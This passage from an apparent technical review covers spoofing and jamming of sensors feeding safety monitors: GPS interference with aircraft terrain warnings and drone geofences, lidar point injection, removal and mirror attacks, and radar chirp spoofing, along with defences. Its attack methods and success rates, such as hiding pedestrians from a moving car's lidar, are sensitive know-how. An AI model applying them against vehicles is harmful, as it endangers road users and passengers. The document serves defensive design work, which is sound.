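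The rates imply that the reports cover about 47 million flights and the recordings about 12.5 million. Per flight, aircraft recorded terrain warnings in cruise alone six times as often as airlines reported them in any phase. The ratio is rough because the two programmes cover different sets of flights, but it suggests that crews do not report most of these warnings. The recordings do not show what caused each warning, but very little terrain comes near cruising altitude, so most of the 15,023 warnings were probably false.

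IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that recorded signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, and barely changed in 2025, at a provisional 57.1. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 79.85 in the table, which comes from the same recording programme. IATA presumably changed how it counts, so only the trend within the newer series is of much use.

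IATA's incident exchange shows 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. These counts depend on which incidents get reported. EASA now lets airlines skip reports of jamming that had no effect on safety, because the volume had become a burden, but it still wants every case of spoofing reported. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a Honeywell manager cites 6,000 spoofing events that EASA reported for 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and a belief that the true number is 50 times higher. Honeywell sells equipment against spoofing, and the manager gives no basis for the multiplier.

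Counts of affected flights come from a third kind of data, the positions that aircraft broadcast. The Swiss company SkAI and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences used these positions to estimate for OPSGROUP that spoofed flights rose from about 300 a day in early 2024 to about 1,500 a day that August. In a news story that KION carried in spring 2026, SkAI's founder cited around 900 affected flights a day. The lower figure may not reflect a real decline, because August 2024 was a peak and the newer figure refers to GPS interference in general. Interference remains geographically widespread. On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 control regions with interference in the previous 30 days and marked ten of them for spoofing.

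OPSGROUP also surveyed flight crews in 2024 and received 1,997 replies. About 70% of respondents rated their concern about the effect of spoofing on flight safety as very high or extreme. Three quarters had experienced spoofing, but OPSGROUP cautions that this share does not apply to pilots in general. People who have experienced a problem are more likely to answer a survey about it. The replies are good evidence of how exposed crews feel, but not of how often anything dangerous happens.

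All of these counts leave out missing warnings, which go unnoticed unless the aircraft was actually heading for the ground. In The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), the vice-president of the Dutch pilots' association calls the absence of warnings equally dangerous. IATA and IFALPA both list missing warnings among the possible effects, but nobody has counted them.

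### Errors that outlast the spoofing

After an aircraft leaves a spoofing area, its screens may show a normal position even though its receiver is still faulty. OPSGROUP explains that the receiver stores each satellite's time-stamped orbit data until they expire. For example, while satellites 1 to 10 are above the horizon, a spoofer might imitate satellites 13 to 20 and send false orbits stamped a few hours into the future.

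1. Jamming makes the receiver lose the real satellites. It locks on to the false ones and stores their orbits.
2. The aircraft leaves the area. The receiver finds satellites 1 to 10 again, and its position and time look correct.
3. An hour or more later, some of the real satellites from the imitated group rise above the horizon. The stored orbits carry a later time stamp than the genuine ones, so the receiver keeps the false data.
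4. As the satellites with good data set one by one, the false orbits come to dominate the calculation, and the position gets steadily worse.

The receiver's consistency checks can exclude one bad satellite, or perhaps a few, but not a majority. OPSGROUP presents this as a plausible worst case and offers one flight as evidence. On 1 August 2024, a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark encountered spoofing early in the flight, and its reported track showed jagged jumps for the rest of the journey. Inertial navigation without GPS would have drifted smoothly. A receiver that keeps restarting with a mixture of good and bad orbits would explain the jumps, though the track alone can't prove it.

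In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

According to OPSGROUP, the terrain computer can retain a spoofed position or altitude in its own memory after the receiver has fully recovered, which is why false alerts surprise crews approaching their destination. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* describes such alerts as routine, sometimes hours after the spoofing. Some crews clear the memory in flight by pulling and resetting a circuit breaker. Operators that do this say the false warnings stop, but the evidence is anecdotal. Many crews also have no approved procedure for it, and on some aircraft the breakers are out of reach.

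The effects can carry over to the aircraft's next flight, so IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) recommends a reset on the ground after every flight that may have encountered interference. It also warns of effects on systems that nobody had listed as dependent on GNSS. Some weather radars, for example, use the aircraft's position to filter out ground echoes. They get that position from the terrain computer, not from the GPS receiver, so an engineer who checked only the systems connected to the receiver would miss the link.

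Stored errors are difficult for designers of runtime monitors because a receiver or monitor that has stored bad data can fail after the attack, far from any transmitter, when everyone has stopped looking for one.

### Silencing the monitor

False alerts can continue from cruise all the way to landing, and crews cannot simply turn down the sound. On many aircraft, they can switch off the forward-looking function. This stops the false alerts but also removes the protection against real terrain ahead, on a flight whose navigation may already be degraded. Only the basic modes remain, and they give little warning time. OPSGROUP's guidance suggests switching the function off at cruising altitude, where there is little terrain to hit, if company procedures allow. The crew must then remember to turn it back on before descending. If the computer still holds a false altitude at that point, the false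 alerts return for the descent, when a genuine alert would matter most.

OPSGROUP reports that false warnings have become so common that pilots who leave the system on treat all its warnings with suspicion and react late. It fears that pilots will come to distrust the basic modes too, even though spoofing doesn't affect them. In 2026, Ron Hay, the president of IFALPA, told the reporters of the KION story that the false warnings were becoming normalized.

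Pilots learn to pull up reflexively when they get a terrain warning, but the OPSGROUP workgroup recommended first taking perhaps five seconds to consider whether the aircraft is at cruising altitude and whether the crew can see the ground. At 250 knots, an aircraft travels about 650 metres in that time. The delay is reasonable at 32,000 feet but could be fatal in a cloudy valley. The same guidance tells crews to obey the basic modes without delay, so a pilot has to work out which mode triggered the warning before deciding how fast to react.

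Obeying a terrain warning immediately can also be risky. Crews who responded to false warnings at cruising altitude have reported their speed dropping quickly into the red band, where a stall is near. A steep climb is a good fallback for an aircraft that is close to the ground and has speed to spare, but it may not be safe in thin air with little spare thrust. False inputs can trigger a fallback in states for which nobody verified it.

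Accident statistics cannot yet show how much this interference has reduced safety. IATA (2026) counted 51 airline accidents of every kind in 38.7 million flights in 2025. With so few accidents, terrain warnings could become much less effective before a rise in crashes into terrain could be distinguished from chance. It is also hard to tell whether interference contributed to a particular crash. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the preliminary report on a fatal King Air crash in New Mexico in May 2026 mentions GPS jamming, but preliminary reports do not determine causes.

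### What the pilot changes

If the terrain system had controlled the aircraft directly, as the F-16's does, it might have flown a pull-up for each of those 15,023 recorded warnings in cruise. The control centre that supplied figures had 36 reported warnings but only 8 reports of uncoordinated climbs. Some crews may have climbed with permission, or without anyone filing a report, but the gap suggests that pilots recognised many of the warnings as false and ignored them.

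This judgement works best when the error is absurd. A captain at 32,000 feet knows there is no mountain ahead, and a few lines of code could detect the same error by comparing the GPS altitude with the pressure altimeter. The designer of an automatic monitor would surely add such a check, so the airliner record may exaggerate how badly a new system would do against crude spoofing. With a smaller error, at night and near high ground, a pilot may be no better able than the monitor to tell whether a warning is false. EASA points out that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

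Unlike software, people can also be startled and grow tired of false alarms. Making a switch automatic doesn't stop its owners from tiring of them. The F-16 pilot who expected his colleagues to turn the system off after one false pull-up was describing the same loss of trust that airline crews now report.

### Geofences on drones

A drone's geofence is a monitor that compares the drone's position with a stored boundary and starts a fallback, such as hovering, returning home or landing, before the drone crosses the boundary. Usually no pilot checks the geofence's decision first. The braking rule for the car and the wall applies again, with *d* as the distance to the boundary. If the reported position is *e* metres too far inside the boundary and the rule includes a margin of *m* metres, the drone stops *e* − *m* metres outside.

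At the rate of drift in Tippenhauer and colleagues' cable experiments, the position error exceeds a 10-metre margin in a little over six seconds.

A breach can be invisible to the monitor if the autopilot uses the same false position. Suppose a drone is hovering 30 metres inside its boundary. A spoofer makes the reported position drift slowly inwards, and the autopilot corrects by flying outwards. The two movements cancel in the data, so the reported position stays at the assigned point while the drone crosses the boundary. The University of Texas team forced its helicopter down in the same way. The team was testing an autopilot, not a geofence, but a geofence using the same receiver would have had the same false position. Running the geofence on a separate computer with verified code protects against a faulty autopilot, but not against this attack unless the geofence also gets its position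 from something other than GNSS.

Forcing a landing is easier because the attacker doesn't need to be subtle. A false position outside the permitted area, or inside a forbidden one, triggers the fallback. Some manufacturers have programmed their drones to stay out of the airspace around airports, so a false position at an airport could ground such a drone wherever it really is. Many spoofers place their victims at airports, but it is unclear whether they do this to trigger geofences, and military drones may not have geofences.

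According to OPSGROUP, police and security agencies also cause false triggers deliberately, jamming or spoofing GPS to force drones to land at borders, at sensitive sites and at events such as the 2024 European football championship. They rely on the same weakness that makes a geofence untrustworthy as a safety monitor, so a drone that could recognise false positions would be safer for its owner but harder for the police to bring down.

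## Lidar: added, displaced and missing returns

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own light, so a monitor that reads one does not depend on faint satellite signals. An attacker can still change the measurement by shining light into the receiver or redirecting the light that the sensor sends out.

### Distance from delay

The light from a pulsed lidar covers the distance to an obstacle twice, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from a distance

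*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. An obstacle 20 metres away returns its echo after 133 nanoseconds, and every further nanosecond adds 15 centimetres. The sensor takes the direction of the echo from where the laser was pointing. A distance and a direction make one point, and a full scan makes a point cloud.

The simplest attack is a relay, which researchers first demonstrated on a lidar in 2015. If the attacker stands at distance *r* and the equipment adds a delay *δ* before sending the lidar's pulse back, the lidar measures

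*d* = *r* + *cδ*/2.

The false point always appears in the attacker's direction, and never closer than the attacker, because the relay's delay cannot be negative. An added delay of 100 nanoseconds puts the point 15 metres farther away. For these reasons, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, consider the relay of little use for inventing obstacles in traffic. But they found that it can hide real ones from a flash lidar, which lights its whole field of view at once. On one such sensor, the relayed light moved an entire row of detections to a much greater distance.

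### Injection by prediction

An attacker 30 metres away who wants to create a phantom object at 10 metres has to send the false pulse before the lidar fires. The pulse must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, but light takes 100 nanoseconds to travel from the attacker to the lidar.

Synchronized injection relies on predicting when the lidar will fire. Older lidars fire on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out where the sensor is in its scan and time false pulses for later firings. By default, most lidars report only the strongest echo in each direction, so a bright false pulse replaces the genuine echo. The attacker can then move each point nearer or farther, but only along its own beam. The false light also affects beams pointing well away from its source. In tests on the Velodyne VLP-16, a widely used older lidar, one attacking device moved points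 across more than 80 degrees of the scan.

The number of points under the attacker's control has grown quickly. Experiments in 2017 managed about 10, later ones about 200, and Sato and colleagues more than 6,000. A car close ahead produces roughly 2,000. With only 200 points, an attacker had to find a pattern that a neural network would mistake for a car, and a purely geometric detector might have been a harder target. With 6,000, the attacker can draw the whole rear of the car, with errors of about 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. (Injected points can also mislead a vehicle that finds its position by matching lidar scans, an attack for which Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, propose an inertial defence.)

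### Removing a real obstacle

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023), in *You Can't See Me*, used synchronized pulses to delete points. Lidars and driving software discard returns from very close to the sensor, because raindrops and the vehicle's own roof cause spurious echoes there. The VLP-16 ignores anything nearer than 40 centimetres, and Baidu's Apollo software extends the limit for this sensor to 90 centimetres. The attacker places bright false echoes inside this zone. The lidar keeps these instead of the weaker genuine echoes, and the filter then discards the false ones, leaving no return in those directions.

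Indoors, Cao and colleagues removed every lidar point in a 45-degree sector. Outdoors, they hid a pedestrian walking 4 metres in front of a parked car. With the car moving at about 5 km/h, they removed at least 90% of a traffic cone's points in 92.7% of scans, and all of them in 83.6%. The method depends on a filter that discards very close returns, and at least one newer lidar measures down to zero distance.

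Sato and colleagues introduced high-frequency removal, which does not require knowing the scan schedule. The attacker sends pulses so rapidly that at least one falls within every measurement. The reported distance then depends on when that pulse happens to arrive. If false pulses arrive every *T* seconds, the reported distances are spread evenly between zero and *cT*/2. A car's compact cluster of points becomes a random scatter along the same beams. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector lost five real cars for more than ten seconds.

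Unlike a jammed GNSS receiver, a lidar jammed in this way keeps producing points and gives no sign of failure. Car-detection software finds no cars in the noise.

### Mirrors

A mirror can both add and remove points without emitting anything. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, describe the geometry. A laser pulse hits the mirror, bounces to some other object and returns by the same path. The lidar assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror at a distance

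*d* = (lidar to mirror) + (mirror to object).

If a mirror 6 metres away reflects a wall 5 metres from it, the lidar records a phantom wall 11 metres away. As with the relay, the false point can only lie beyond the mirror. A mirror can also hide whatever stands behind it by deflecting the pulses.

Yahia and colleagues used a mirror measuring 60 by 40 centimetres to hide a traffic cone 4 metres from a stationary car. The cone vanished at all four angles they tried. They also drove towards an array of mirror tiles at 8 km/h, and a phantom object appeared in every trial. Two tiles produced a sparse cluster of points, while six produced one about the size and shape of a vehicle. Such phantoms caused false emergency braking on a test vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware.

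The attacker has to put a physical object in the lidar's view, and these tests took place at walking or jogging pace. But a mirror returns the lidar's own light, so the sensor cannot reject it as foreign. *MirrorGuard* (November 2026) presents a software method that removes the phantom returns point by point. A monitor should use such a filter with care, because deleting a genuine point could keep the monitor from triggering when it should.

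### Nine lidars compared

Nearly all early attacks targeted the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, three from an older generation and six newer, and found that an attacker could inject a chosen pattern only on the VLP-16. The table shows their results for seven of the nine.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points injected | Points removed by high-frequency pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
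| Velodyne VLP-16 | fixed timing | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | fixed timing, two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Robosense Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Intel L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

On the VLP-32c, one false pulse reaches two receivers at once, so the points move in pairs, and both points in a pair are always at the same distance. The Velodyne VLS-128 has the same limitation with groups of eight. The ninth sensor was the flash lidar that the relay affected. The OS1-32 did well because it uses an unusual wavelength, and the team could not buy a strong enough laser at that wavelength. That protection would weaken if the wavelength became popular.

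Timing randomization varies the interval between firings, originally to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. An attacker can't predict the next pulse, so injected points land at random distances. Sato and colleagues report standard deviations for these errors from 1.5 metres on the Helios to 110 metres on the flash lidar. These figures seem to be twice what they should be. The Helios varies its timing by 5 nanoseconds, which is equivalent to 0.75 metres using *d* = *ct*/2. The same factor of two appears in the figures for the other sensors.

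Even so, random timing made it much harder to imitate a car. In simulations with five detectors trained on the same dataset, the success rate of injection fell from 80–100% to an average of 16–34%. Because the simulations used the larger errors, the real benefit may be smaller, especially on the Helios. The training data also mattered, as versions of one detector trained on two other datasets still accepted the phantom in 90% and 100% of cases. They could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made them easy to fool with false points but hard to stop from detecting real cars. A monitor's designer faces the same trade-off when deciding how many points count as an obstacle.

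Pulse fingerprinting lets a lidar check whether an echo came from its own pulses. The XT32 appears to send two pulses for each measurement and vary the gap between them, accepting an echo only if its gap matches. Rapid false pulses occasionally match by chance, which explains the 113 points that got through. Fingerprinting was a strong defence against removal. Sato and colleagues simulated a car driven by Apollo at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan, with high-frequency removal beginning 18 metres or more before it. The car crashed in all ten runs at each starting distance with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, and in none with the XT32. Fingerprinting did little against injection, however, because the detectors usually reported a phantom car from a random hundred of its points.

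### Road tests at 60 km/h

These measurements used stationary sensors at distances of up to 10 metres. Whether anyone could hit a lidar on a moving car remained doubtful, because an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues described a system in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that could aim at a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. It tracked the lidar by the infrared light that a lidar has to emit to work.

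The tests took place on a closed, straight, flat road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres beside the lane, and the attacking device stood 10 metres from the pedestrian. A human driver approached them four times at each of six speeds, and the team ran a detector on the recorded points. The team used high-frequency removal against the Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprint. The Hesai AT128 does have a fingerprint, so the team attacked it with an adaptive version that fires much faster. This version fires only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden, and the laser cools during the rest of the scan.

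The table gives the results at 60 km/h, as percentages of scans.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: removal succeeded | Horizon: detected without attack | AT128: removal succeeded | AT128: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 100 | 89 | 100 | 70 |
| 30–40 m | 100 | 100 | 87 | 53 |
| 20–30 m | 96 | 100 | 50 | 49 |
| 10–20 m | 85 | 100 | 72 | 50 |

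On the Horizon, the attack removed the pedestrian from at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 metres away, which is the car's braking distance at 60 km/h without any reaction time. With the delay, margin and braking strength of the earlier example, a monitor would have to trigger at about 24 metres, where the pedestrian was still missing from almost every scan. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

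The AT128 results are harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at close range to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light, but even without an attack, the detector they used found the pedestrian in only about half of the scans between 20 and 40 metres. The 50% at 20 to 30 metres is therefore hardly evidence of anything, though the long-range figures show that fast enough pulses can defeat a fingerprint on the road. Stationary tests also showed that fingerprinting, which had prevented every simulated crash, was not sufficient against the adaptive attack. That attack removed 96% of the points in a limited sector of the XT32's view and hid a real car 12 metres away in 98% of scans for 15 seconds.

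Against the older VLP-32c, the team also injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall had about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it.

In the final tests, Autoware controlled a small vehicle with a VLP-32c. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an SUV-sized inflatable dummy. Under the high-frequency removal attack, it drove into the dummy at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for an injected wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The test site and the need to avoid damage kept speeds low, so no experiment tested the attacks on a car that software was driving at high speed.

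These last tests are especially relevant to monitors because Autoware found obstacles by grouping nearby points into clusters, not by using a neural network. Designers choose simple geometric methods like this one for their transparency. The scattered points no longer formed a cluster, so the software detected no obstacle to stop for.

### Why stronger codes are difficult

A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it needs more pulses for each measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so each of *N* pulses gets 1/*N* of it, and the lidar's range falls roughly as 1/√*N*. Using four pulses instead of one roughly halves the range.

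How much this loss of range matters depends on the vehicle. A delivery robot that can stop within 5 metres could give up most of a 100-metre range, but a car on a motorway could not. Sato and colleagues suggest moving to wavelengths that the eye tolerates better, such as 1,550 nanometres, or designing codes that carry more randomness in fewer pulses. They strongly recommend random timing, since it doesn't affect eye safety or range and takes little processing time. Manufacturers developed both the codes and random timing to prevent interference between lidars, so there may be room to strengthen them.

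### A monitor that checks raw points

A monitor can work without object detection, so that it has no neural network for an attacker to fool. It looks only at lidar points in the vehicle's path and above the road, and brakes if any group of them lies within the trigger distance.

Injection can easily stop such a vehicle. Random timing prevents an attacker from forming a convincing car shape, but points can trigger this monitor without one. If ten close points are enough, the hundred or so that got past the XT32's fingerprint could trigger it. A higher threshold would make the monitor less sensitive to stray points, but it would also miss more small or distant obstacles.

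Removing returns is more dangerous. A beam pointed at the sky returns nothing, so programmers may treat "no return" as free space. If they do, the attack by Cao and colleagues makes the monitor fail to trigger, because it leaves an empty sector where the pedestrian was. The detection bound of Perception Simplex does not protect against this, because it holds only for genuine returns.

High-frequency removal leaves scattered points instead of a gap. If the false distances were spread evenly over 100 metres, about a fifth would fall within the nearest 20 metres, and a strict monitor would brake. Braking would be a false trigger on an empty road but correct if the noise were hiding a pedestrian. However, many systems discard isolated points as rain or dust. If the monitor does this first and then treats the cleaned-up space as free, the jamming causes a missed trigger. Clustering had much the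 same effect when Autoware drove into the dummy.

### Treating missing returns as unknown

A safer monitor would sort the directions in its path into three classes:

- **Occupied:** a group of returns lies within the trigger distance.
- **Free:** the returns come from the road surface or from something beyond the trigger distance.
- **Unknown:** there is no return, or a filter has discarded it.

It would start the fallback for both occupied and unknown directions. This is workable because a lidar normally gets returns from the road. A beam that leaves a sensor 1.8 metres high and points 5 degrees downward should hit a flat road 20.6 metres away, so the lower beams in each direction should return something even when the upper beams meet only open sky.

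Cao and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind, which raises an alarm if a scan has a horizontal gap in its points wider than one degree. The rule detected their removal attack in all 3,000 synthetic scenes and all 611 recorded ones. It was correct on 99.98% of about 7,480 ordinary scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, which corresponds to one or two false alarms.

At ten scans per second, even an error rate of 0.02% gives a false alarm about every eight minutes, which is too often if every alarm triggers full braking. The true rate could be lower, because several bad scans in a row may have one cause. It could also be much higher in rain, because a wet road can reflect the beams away like a mirror. Glass and glossy paint can do the same.

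Keeping the last good scan in memory for a short time would reduce unnecessary braking. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 15 metres per second, with a trigger distance of 20 metres, and its last good scan showed 40 metres of free road. If the returns then disappear, the monitor can subtract the distance travelled from those 40 metres, which gives it 20 metres, or 1.3 seconds, before it must brake. Most brief dropouts would therefore have no effect. However, the stored scan covers only obstacles that were already there, and a pedestrian could step into the road while the monitor was relying on it.

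When the gap lasts, the vehicle has to stop. Sato and colleagues recommend at least slowing down, as human drivers do when they cannot see well. A monitor could slow the car gradually if it still had a clear view of the nearest part of the road. With 10 metres of verified road and the same delay, margin and brakes, the car could travel at up to 9.6 metres per second (34 km/h). If the lidar received no returns from the road ahead, no speed would be safe once the memory ran out.

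Requiring visible road handles missing returns better than displaced ones. On a VLP-16, an attacker could in principle move a pedestrian's points back to where the road should be, and the monitor would count that direction as free. Random timing should make this very difficult, because the points would scatter instead of forming a flat surface. With both defenses, an attacker should still be able to stop the car but rarely make it drive on. This reasoning is based on how the attacks work and still needs to be tested.

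Mirrors are an exception even in theory. A vertical mirror reflects a flat road as a flat surface at the same height, so the road seems to continue behind the glass. The returns are genuine echoes with the right timing and fingerprint. A monitor that checks for road would detect it, and could let the vehicle drive into the mirror and whatever it hides.

### Recovering the hidden echo

During jamming, the genuine echo still reaches the lidar. The sensor records how the light varies over the whole measurement, called the full waveform, but normally keeps only the strongest peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the waveform to recover the scene.

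PULSAR-Net is a neural network that filters out spoofed pulses in lidars that measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses appear in every receiver at the same moment. Genuine echoes arrive at different times because the lidar's beams hit different things. PULSAR-Net compares the waveforms, marks the attacker's pulses and removes them. The sensor then picks the strongest remaining peak.

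Yoshida and colleagues trained the network only on synthetic data and tested it on a lidar developed with a major supplier, using 700 scans with 3,106 labelled vehicles. Under real jamming, the network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h. This is a large improvement on the jammed lidar, which detected almost nothing, but a monitor could not rely on the network alone because it missed more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles in driving scenes.

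It also brings a neural network back into the monitor's input. If the network misclassified a real echo as an attack and deleted it, the obstacle would never reach the verified code. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms would avoid this, but it recovered less than half of the points on the synthetic data, compared with 82% to 90% for the network. Identical pulses in many receivers are strong evidence of jamming, so a more cautious monitor could use a simple check for them and mark the affected directions as unknown, without trying to reconstruct what is there. The main controller could use the reconstructed scene to drive more smoothly while the monitor applied its stricter rule.

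### Frequency-modulated lidar

Some newer lidars measure distance with frequency modulation instead of timed pulses. They send out a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls steadily, and mix the returning light with a copy of the outgoing beam. The outgoing frequency has changed by the time an echo returns, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Motion adds a further shift, which gives the speed along the beam.

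This design ought to resist the attacks described above that use ordinary laser pulses, because light without the sensor's own frequency pattern produces no steady difference. A mirror could probably still fool the sensor, because it returns the sensor's own light with the correct pattern. A relay that could delay the light without disturbing it would probably have the same effect. Strong foreign light might also overload the receiver.

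Few measurements exist to test this reasoning. Sato and colleagues could not include frequency-modulated sensors in their comparison of nine lidars, and say only that these sensors' vulnerability may differ. Random timing and fingerprints looked stronger before anyone attacked them directly, so a designer should not yet treat frequency modulation as authentication.

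## Radar: false targets, hidden targets and interference

Emergency-braking systems often use radar because it works in fog and darkness and measures speed as well as distance. Most car radars work on the same principle as frequency-modulated lidar. Researchers have attacked such radars by imitating their signals and by returning those signals slightly altered.

### From chirp to distance

A frequency-modulated radar transmits chirps, which are short signals whose frequency rises at a steady rate. An echo returns at a lower frequency than the one the radar is sending by then. For a target at distance *d*, the difference, called the beat frequency, is

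*f* = 2*dS*/*c*,

where *S* is the chirp's slope, or how fast its frequency rises, and *c* is the speed of light. At a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a target 50 metres away gives a beat frequency of 10 MHz. A change of 1 MHz makes the target appear 5 metres nearer or farther. Several targets produce several beat frequencies at once, and the radar separates them with a Fourier transform.

To measure speed, the radar sends a series of chirps, called a frame, and compares the phase of the echoes, which is their position within the wave's cycle. At 77 GHz, the wavelength is only 3.9 millimetres. If a car approaches a wall at 15 metres per second and the chirps start 20 microseconds apart, the car gets 0.3 millimetres closer between chirps. The round trip shortens by 0.6 millimetres, which changes the phase by about 55 degrees. For a phase change *Δφ* in radians, a wavelength *λ* and an interval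 *T* between chirps, the speed is

*v* = *λΔφ*/(4*πT*).

Phase repeats after a full cycle, so reported speeds in this example wrap around beyond 49 metres per second in either direction.

The radar also uses phase to find an echo's direction, because an echo from one side reaches some of the receiving antennas slightly later than others, so its phase differs between them.

### Imitating the chirps

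An attacker can transmit chirps with the victim's slope and time them to look like an echo. A timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves the false target by 3 metres. The radar also filters out high beat frequencies, typically those above 10 to 20 MHz, so at the slope in the example a false chirp must arrive within roughly half a microsecond of the right moment. Graff and Humphreys therefore consider stray signals unlikely to look like a lasting object (*Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, 2023). But an attacker who controls the signal's timing and frequency can place a false object at any distance and speed.

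In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, Ordean and Garcia (2022) demonstrated an over-the-air attack at 77 GHz, the band that most new car radars use. Two identical radars faced each other 4 metres apart. The attacking radar used the victim's chirp settings but was not synchronised with it. Using two transmitting antennas, it made the victim report two false objects at different angles, both approaching at 0.016 metres per second.

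The same signals also hid real objects. Many radars use an adaptive threshold, which compares the signal at each distance with the average at neighbouring distances and reports an object only where the signal stands out. The attack raised the noise until the real objects no longer stood out. A variant that uses a ranked value instead of the average still detected one of the objects, a metal reflector designed to give a strong echo.

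These results show that imitation works at the right frequency, but the conditions were easy. The radars were stationary and close together, and the victim's chirps lasted 512 microseconds, about 25 times as long as the interval in the example above. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists the practical obstacles on a road: the false signal weakens with distance, faking an angle requires precise control, and shifting an object's apparent position requires a continuous sequence of false signals.

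### Learning the settings during the attack

An attacker on the road would not normally know the victim's radar settings. In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) built a system that measures the chirp slope, chirp interval and frame timing while the victim's radar is running. It needs only about six frames, or 0.2 seconds at a typical frame rate. It then adds a false target, hides a real one, or does both at once so that a real target seems to have moved.

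MadRadar hides a target by placing a smeared false echo around it, which raises the adaptive threshold at that distance and speed. The noise elsewhere in the radar's view hardly changes, so a monitor that checks the overall noise level would probably miss the attack. The rule suggested for lidar, treating missing returns as unknown, would not help much either, because a radar usually receives little from the road surface even without an attack.

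In simulations at 77 GHz, more than 90% of the attacked frames contained a successful false target. Of these targets, 90% were within 1.28 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended speed. A few large misses raised the average distance error to 4.29 metres for one of the two radars.

With the attacker 75 metres away, the simulated hiding attack became much more effective once the target was more than about 25 metres from the victim. At that distance, the attacker's signal and the target's echo are about equally strong. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the radar signal spreads out both on the way to the target and on the way back, while the attacker's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. As a car approaches, its echo eventually overpowers the attack.

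Whether the obstacle reappears in time depends on the car's speed. With the braking strength, delay and margin used in the earlier examples, a monitor must trigger at 20 metres when the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, so the obstacle would reappear just in time. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the monitor must trigger at 49 metres, where the obstacle would probably still be hidden. A closer attacker is also more dangerous, because with the same transmitter at half the distance, the two signals would not be equally strong until about 18 metres.

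The road tests used a 1.5 GHz prototype because the team's equipment could not reach 77 GHz. The prototype radar could only distinguish objects that were at least about 6 metres apart. Over 100 trials, 90% of false targets were within 9.67 metres and 1.80 metres per second of the intended distance and speed. In one test, the attacker and victim stood 15 metres apart while a car drove away at 9 metres per second. The car was at 50 metres when the hiding attack began, and it immediately disappeared from the victim's detections.

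In another test, the attacking car drove away from the victim's car at 13 metres per second, while the victim's car followed at 4.5 metres per second. The victim's radar lost the real car and reported a false one coming towards it. Hunt and colleagues processed the radar data after the drive, and no braking system acted on it. The tests show that an attacker can learn a radar's settings and use them in real time on moving vehicles, but not how well the attack would work on the road at 77 GHz, where the timing is much more demanding.

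### Shifting the radar's own signal

A reflector with electronics can avoid the timing problem by receiving the radar's chirp, shifting its frequency and sending it back. Vennam, Jain and colleagues published this approach in *mmSpoof* in 2023. Unlike the delay added by a lidar relay, a frequency shift can also make a target appear nearer. Raising the returning chirp's frequency brings it closer to the outgoing frequency, which lowers the beat frequency, so the radar calculates a shorter distance.

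The shift also changes the phase from one chirp to the next, and therefore the reported speed. An attacker can control distance and speed separately because speed responds to much smaller shifts. In the 77 GHz example, a shift of about 5 kHz changes the reported speed by 10 metres per second but the distance by less than 3 centimetres. A larger shift can change the distance without affecting the speed, because the reported speed wraps around when the phase turns through a full cycle between chirps. A shift of 50 kHz produces exactly one full cycle and moves the target by 25 centimetres.

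Vennam and colleagues tested the reflector outdoors on a commercial 24 GHz radar. With both devices stationary and 30 to 100 metres apart, they independently controlled the distance and speed that the radar reported. They then put the radar on a moving car and added 30 metres to the true distance and 2 metres per second to the true speed. The median errors, compared with a lidar, were 1.8% in distance and 2.7% in speed. This is the best road evidence for a precise false target, although it comes from an older frequency band.

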